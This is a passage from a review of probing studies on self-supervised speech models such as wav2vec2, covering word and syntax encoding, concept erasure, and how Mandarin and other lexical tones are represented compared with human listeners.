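A probe for vocabulary might likewise recognise a word only from its sounds. Huo and Dunbar (2026) tested this in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* They used a regression to predict each frame's activations from its phoneme, subtracted the prediction, and tried to decode the word from what remained. In the middle layers of wav2vec2, this reduced a phoneme probe's accuracy from about 84% to 27%, but word accuracy stayed at roughly 90%. Even when they subtracted predictions based on sequences of three phonemes, a probe on the best layers identified words with accuracy well above the baselines.

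So wav2vec2 seems to represent words as more than short strings of sounds, which makes vocabulary a serious rival explanation for decodable syntax. One could test that explanation with the same subtraction, by removing what word identity predicts and checking whether syntax is still decodable.

### Whether a model uses what it encodes

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the encoding probe, like decoding probes, can't show that the model uses syntax to predict masked audio or to transcribe speech.

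The amount of variance a feature explains isn't a reliable guide to its importance either. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned two yes-or-no classifications, one based on a simple feature of the input and the other on a complicated one, and made both correctly on new data. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one about 5%, even though the network needed both equally. Features learned earlier also tended to explain more variance. Since the Dutch wav2vec2 learned syntax last, a small contribution from syntax might partly reflect when the model learned it.

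To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene on the model. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed erasing the property from the representation and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. A probe on BERT's representations correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Erasing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words when those words were visible in its input.

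There is good evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information. The original test erased so much from the model's representations that deleting random directions could do similar damage, so Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated it with more precise methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. With LEACE, erasing detailed part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 71%, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 94%.

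In *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024) used LEACE to erase the speaker's gender from each layer of a wav2vec2 model fine-tuned for transcription. Gender had been easy to decode, but removing it raised the model's word error rate on LibriSpeech only from 2.76% to 2.77%. HuBERT's error rate rose more, from 2.07% to 2.90%.

An equivalent experiment on syntax would have to make sure the erasure was complete. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) found that BERT stores information about gender redundantly, so much of it can still be decoded after removing the directions an ordinary classifier relies on. If wav2vec2 stores syntax in a similar way, an incomplete erasure could leave performance unchanged even though the model depends on syntax.

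## Testing for lexical tone, and comparing models with listeners

The Mandarin syllable *ma* can mean "mother", "hemp", "horse" or "scold", depending on its pitch. The pitch stays high in *mā* (tone 1), rises in *má* (tone 2), dips low in *mǎ* (tone 3) and falls steeply in *mà* (tone 4). The main physical cue is fundamental frequency (F0), the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. Voice quality, such as the creak that often comes with tone 3, is another cue.

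F0 at a single moment doesn't identify a tone, because a low tone in a high voice can have a higher F0 than a high tone in a deep one. Neighbouring syllables also affect how a tone is pronounced. When two third tones meet, speakers pronounce the first as a second tone, so *nǐ hǎo* ("hello") becomes *ní hǎo*. Linguists call this kind of change tone sandhi.

In their 2024 study, Shen and colleagues took the tone labels from Pinyin, the standard romanisation of Mandarin, which gives the tone a syllable has on its own. The first syllable of *nǐ hǎo* is therefore labelled tone 3, although speakers pronounce it with tone 2. A probe that followed the pitch perfectly would be marked wrong on such syllables.

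### How the tone probe worked

The researchers compared wav2vec2 models that other groups had pre-trained on five languages.

| Training language | Tonal | Hours of pre-training audio |
|---|---|---|
| English | No | 960 |
| French | No | 1,000 |
| Mandarin | Yes | 1,000 |
| Cantonese | Yes | 2,800 |
| Vietnamese | Yes | 13,000 |

They ran each model on recordings of Mandarin read aloud in a laboratory, averaged the frames within each syllable and trained a ridge classifier to choose among the four tones. They trained it on 223,851 syllables and tested it on another 45,772. They left out the neutral tone, which occurs mostly in unstressed syllables and varies more.

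No string of phonemes appears in both the training set and the test set. If *ma* is in the test set, the training set has no *ma* in any tone. Otherwise the probe could predict tone without using pitch. For example, if most recordings of *shi* had tone 4, the probe could recognise the consonant and vowel, predict tone 4 and usually be right. Shen and colleagues suspect that this happened in a 2014 study by Neville Ryant and colleagues, whose classifier had an error rate of only 15.56% with spectral features (MFCCs) alone and did no better when it also received F0.

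The three baselines were 21 F0 values from around the middle of the syllable, MFCCs from the same window, and a Chinese version of BERT. Since Chinese characters don't mark tone, BERT's score shows how much of the tone one can guess from the way words are used.

### Tonal and non-tonal training languages

On Mandarin, every layer of every model beat all three baselines, and BERT did worst. So a model can represent Mandarin tone after training only on English or French. English speakers also use pitch, for stress and intonation, so tracking it probably helps a model identify hidden stretches of English during training.

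Models trained on tonal languages did better overall. The difference was clearest in the last layers, where accuracy dropped sharply in the English and French models but much less in the others.

The Cantonese model did slightly better than the English one on Vietnamese tones, mainly in the later layers, but the Mandarin model behaved much like the English one. Training on one tonal language therefore doesn't always help with another. Shen and colleagues think the most likely reason is that Vietnamese tones depend more on voice quality, whereas Mandarin tones depend mostly on F0.

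The models differ in training data and architecture as well as language. The Vietnamese model was trained on 13 times as much audio as the Mandarin one, and the Cantonese model has a different architecture with almost twice as many parameters. The fairest comparison is between the English and Mandarin models, which were each trained on about 1,000 hours of audio.

Gogoi, Kalita and colleagues (2025), in *Tone recognition in low-resource languages of North-East India*, give a good reason to think the amount of data matters. They tested four wav2vec2 models on three tonal languages that none of the models had been trained on. For Ao, the F1 scores (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) from each model's best layer were as follows.

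| Pre-training | F1 on Ao tones |
|---|---|
| Mandarin, 1,000 hours | 68.8% |
| English, 960 hours | 71.9% |
| Mandarin, 10,000 hours | 73.9% |
| Vietnamese, 13,000 hours | 74.9% |

The English model also beat the smaller Mandarin model on Mizo, which has rising and falling tones like Mandarin. Gogoi and colleagues conclude that tonal pre-training consistently helps, but their results don't support that when the amount of data is about equal. They did find the same steeper drop in the English model's late layers.

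Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, repeated part of Shen and colleagues' 2024 study, adding an untrained control and Thai as a test language. They used English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese models. (They list 7,600 hours of audio for the French model, not 1,000.) Tone accuracy peaked in the middle layers of all four trained models and fell towards the final layers.

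A model did somewhat better on the language it was trained on, but only from about layers 4 to 6 onwards, where accuracy kept rising for that language and levelled off or fell for the others. Every model had the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the advantage. The advantage was largest, though, for Vietnamese, which had by far the most training data.

Better pitch tracking doesn't seem to explain the middle-layer peak either. De la Fuente and Jurafsky (2024), in *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models*, found that tone was easiest to decode from layer 8 of a Mandarin wav2vec2, while pitch (F0) was hardest to decode from layer 7.

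### What fine-tuning for transcription does

In the 2024 study, fine-tuning a Mandarin model to transcribe Mandarin made it better at Mandarin tones, while fine-tuning an English model on English made it worse at them. The same happened with Vietnamese and English models on Vietnamese tones.

Shen and colleagues explain this by whether transcription requires tone. *Mā* and *mǎ* have the same consonant and vowel but are written with different characters, so a model that transcribes Mandarin needs the tone to choose between them. Vietnamese spelling marks tone directly. A model that transcribes English doesn't need tone, so fine-tuning can discard it.

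Fine-tuning on English transcription doesn't always cause this loss, however. Kim, Um and Kim (2025), in *How Far Do SSL Speech Models Listen for Tone?*, fine-tuned XLS-R, a relative of wav2vec2 pre-trained on 128 languages, and tested it on Burmese, Thai, Lao and Vietnamese tones. Fine-tuning it to transcribe the test language helped most and Mandarin came second, but even English transcription improved on the purely pre-trained model. Fine-tuning to recognise emotion, gender or speakers made almost no difference, even though all three tasks can draw on pitch. XLS-R's pre-training data included tonal languages, which may be why English transcription didn't hurt it.

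Kim and colleagues also measured which parts of the audio most affected the tone probe. After fine-tuning on the test language, these parts covered roughly the stretch that carries the tone, about 100 milliseconds in Burmese and Thai and 180 in Lao and Vietnamese. After fine-tuning on emotion or speakers, they were much longer than that stretch.

### How tone is stored alongside other information

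Since tone, speaker and speech sound all shape the same audio, Gubian and colleagues tested whether the models represent them separately. For each of the three, they averaged the vectors in each category, such as each tone, and found the directions in which these averages differ. Then they removed one set of directions and measured how much of the variation in another remained. A score of 1 means the two sets are at right angles, so removing one leaves the other intact.

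The scores were high for all the combinations and depended little on the training language. Tone was less separate from speaker than speech sounds were, and the trained models improved less on the untrained network for this pair. Tone was most separate from speech sounds in Mandarin, then Vietnamese, then Thai. The languages themselves follow the same order, as a syllable's consonants and vowels barely help predict its tone in Mandarin but help more in Thai. This evidence makes it less likely that tone probes merely recognise vowels and consonants, though Gubian and colleagues call it far from conclusive.

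Tone accounts for less of the variation in a model's vectors than speech sounds do. Many speech systems replace each vector with the nearest of a few hundred cluster centres. In *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, Osakuade and King (2026) found that doing this to a Mandarin HuBERT with 500 clusters cut the F1 for tone from 0.94 to 0.70, while the F1 for vowel identity stayed at 0.99. Subtracting a rough estimate of the speech sound and clustering the remainder raised the F1 for tone to 0.79.

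### Comparing models with listeners

The accuracy of a probe trained on tone labels isn't directly comparable with a listener's. *Prosodic ABX* (Sun, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that requires no training. Each trial has three recordings of the same syllable. A and X have the same tone but different speakers, and B has a different tone. The model is right if its representation of X is closer to that of A than to that of B. Listeners hear the same kind of triplet and say whether X sounds more like A or B.

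Guessing would be wrong half the time. Native Mandarin listeners were wrong 2% of the time, and the best layer of the best of 17 models was wrong 5% of the time. Japanese listeners beat the models by more on pitch accent, with 9% errors against 19%. The models did better on English stress, where native listeners were wrong 29% of the time and even the worst model was wrong only 26% of the time. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores makes the models look a little better than they are, but they clearly represent tone strongly enough for it to affect plain distances, at least when the consonants and vowels are the same.

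Shen and colleagues asked whether the same tone contrasts are difficult for models and people. They trained their own wav2vec2 models, one on 710 hours of English and one on 712 hours of Mandarin, so that the amounts of data were nearly equal. Using a separate probe for each pair of tones, they found that the two models differed most in distinguishing tone 1 from tone 4 and tone 2 from tone 3.

These are roughly the pairs that English speakers struggle with. The evidence is better for tones 2 and 3, which both have a rising part when speakers pronounce them in isolation. *Perception of Different Tone Contrasts at Sub-Lexical and Lexical Levels*, a study of Dutch learners, reviews earlier work in which one group of English speakers had persistent trouble with tones 1 and 4. But another group, with two to three years of Mandarin, identified tones 1 and 4 about 90% of the time, and tones 2 and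 3 about 70% of the time.

The consonant comparison is harder to interpret. English speakers tend to hear Mandarin *sh* and *x* as English "sh", *ch*, *zh* and *q* as "ch", and *s*, *z* and *c* as "s". An English model with the same difficulty should do worse than a Mandarin one at telling the consonants in each group apart. The two models differed on *sh* and *x* but scored nearly the same on the other two groups. Shen and colleagues count the consonant results as similar to human perception, though the scores on those two groups seem to show the opposite.

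### The order of learning

Several studies have found that infants become sensitive to tone earlier than to vowels and consonants. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2017) found in *Perception and Representation of Lexical Tones in Native Mandarin-Learning Infants and Toddlers* that Mandarin-learning infants aged 4 to 13 months could tell tone 2 from tone 3, and that the older infants were no better than the younger ones.

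Shen and colleagues found no similar head start in their two models. Accuracy on tones and on consonants rose together, and both had passed the F0 and MFCC baselines soon after 10,000 training steps. However, they saved the models only every 5,000 steps, so they could have missed a difference at the very beginning. Classification accuracy may also be a poor measure here. De Heer Kloots and colleagues chose other measures for their Dutch models because earlier work had found classifiers less sensitive to small changes during training.

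Later evidence makes an early difference more plausible. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained HuBERT and wav2vec2 on English and probed them from step 100 on. The table gives F1 at the best layer, with a range where the two models differ.

| Property | After 100 steps | After 650,000 steps |
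|---|---|---|
| Pitch above or below the speaker's median | 0.74 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Boundaries between speech sounds | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76–0.79 |
| Which of 38 phonemes | 0.18 | 0.76–0.83 |

Pitch was largely decodable at the start of training, while phoneme identity took much longer. Boundaries were also decodable early, even though they belong with consonants and vowels rather than with pitch. Tanibata and colleagues conclude that the order in which properties emerge depends on how far each is from the raw sound, which also fits the finding that syntax emerged late in the Dutch models.

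This is weak support for a child-like order. After 100 steps a network has learned very little, so most of the early pitch score probably comes from the audio and the architecture. It is also much easier to guess whether pitch is high or low than to guess one of 38 phonemes. English has no lexical tone, so the study can't show when a Mandarin model would learn to tell *má* from *mǎ*. Tanibata and colleagues use infant research only as a source of hypotheses.

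A different kind of network gave a result closer to children's. Schenck and Beguš (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning and Representation of Mandarin Tonal Categories by a Generative CNN*, trained a network without tone labels to produce Mandarin syllables and sort its own output into four categories. When trained on men and women together, it produced something like the falling and high tones, the two that children get right first, but no clear rising or dipping tone. However, this was the result at the end of training, not a stage on the way to all four tones. The categories explained only about 2% of the variance in the F0 of its output.

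### The same syllable after different tones

Recognising a tone in running speech requires allowing for the tone before it. Tone 3 usually starts fairly low. After tone 1 or tone 2, which end high, the voice has to come down, so tone 3 starts higher and looks more like the falling tone 4. After a tone 4, which ends low, another tone 4 starts lower and looks more like tone 3. Listeners correct for this, so they report an ambiguous syllable as tone 3 more often after tone 1 or 2, and as tone 4 more often after tone 4. When they hear the syllable on its own, their answers fall in between.

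In *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026) tested whether wav2vec2 does the same. They used recordings of 40 speakers to make about 192,000 stimuli, arranged in about 13,700 series. In each series, a syllable moved from tone 4 to tone 3 in 14 steps, either on its own or after a syllable in tone 1, 2 or 4. They ran the stimuli through a Mandarin model pre-trained on 1,000 hours of speech and a version of it fine-tuned for transcription.

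One test needed no training. For each stimulus $X$, they measured how close its averaged vector was to the two ends of its own series:

$$\mathrm{sim}(X, T4) = 1 - \frac{D(X, T4)}{D(X, T4) + D(X, T3)}$$

$D$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way. If a stimulus is 0.1 from the tone 4 end and 0.3 from the tone 3 end, the similarity is 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75. A model that compensated as people do would give the same syllable a lower value after tone 1 or 2 than in isolation, and a higher value after tone 4.

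The pre-trained model showed no such shift in any layer. Adding a preceding syllable changed the values slightly, but not in the way compensation would. The fine-tuned model showed small shifts in its later layers. After tone 1, ambiguous syllables moved towards tone 3, as they do for listeners. But tone 2 patterned with tone 4, which it doesn't do for listeners.

In the other test, Kirby and colleagues trained linear probes on 7,200 natural syllables to tell tone 3 from tone 4. The probes reached up to 99% accuracy on held-out speakers, and with both models, their classifications of the artificial stimuli depended on the preceding tone. Layer 8 of the fine-tuned model gave the closest match to human answers. On isolated syllables, however, the probes, unlike listeners, did not switch from tone 4 to tone 3 along the series. With the fine-tuned model, they mostly classified the syllables as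 tone 4, regardless of pitch.

Kirby and colleagues infer that people have a general idea of each tone, which context then biases, while the models depend on context more broadly. They suggest that human-like compensation may require some supervised training, from which the learner can learn that tones exist. The probes were themselves trained on tone labels, so the compensation they showed may not come from pre-training alone.

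The failure on isolated syllables has other possible explanations. The probes learned from syllables inside whole utterances, whose vectors contain information from the surrounding speech, but were tested on syllables with no surrounding speech. Many speakers also end an isolated tone 3 with a rise, which the stimuli lacked. The bias towards tone 4 might arise because it is the most frequent tone, though Kirby and colleagues say they have no firm explanation. Sun and colleagues' models distinguished isolated syllables well when these were compared with each other, which suggests that the mismatch between training and test syllables is at least part of the problem. However, Sun and colleagues used natural recordings with clear rather than ambiguous tones.

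An earlier study by Marianne de Heer Kloots and Willem Zuidema found that a pre-trained English wav2vec2 does take context into account for sounds between *r* and *l*. Tone may be harder because so much else affects F0, including the speaker's range, the intonation of the sentence and the neighbouring consonants.

Kirby and colleagues also object to inferring from a probe's high score that a model "encodes" tonal context. They prefer to say that the categories are *accessible*, since the probe may be relying on correlated properties. The same caution applies to the 2024 study, which trained and tested its probes on different syllables. This rules out syllable identity as one such property, but the probes show only that tone is accessible in these models, not that the models have tone categories like a listener's.
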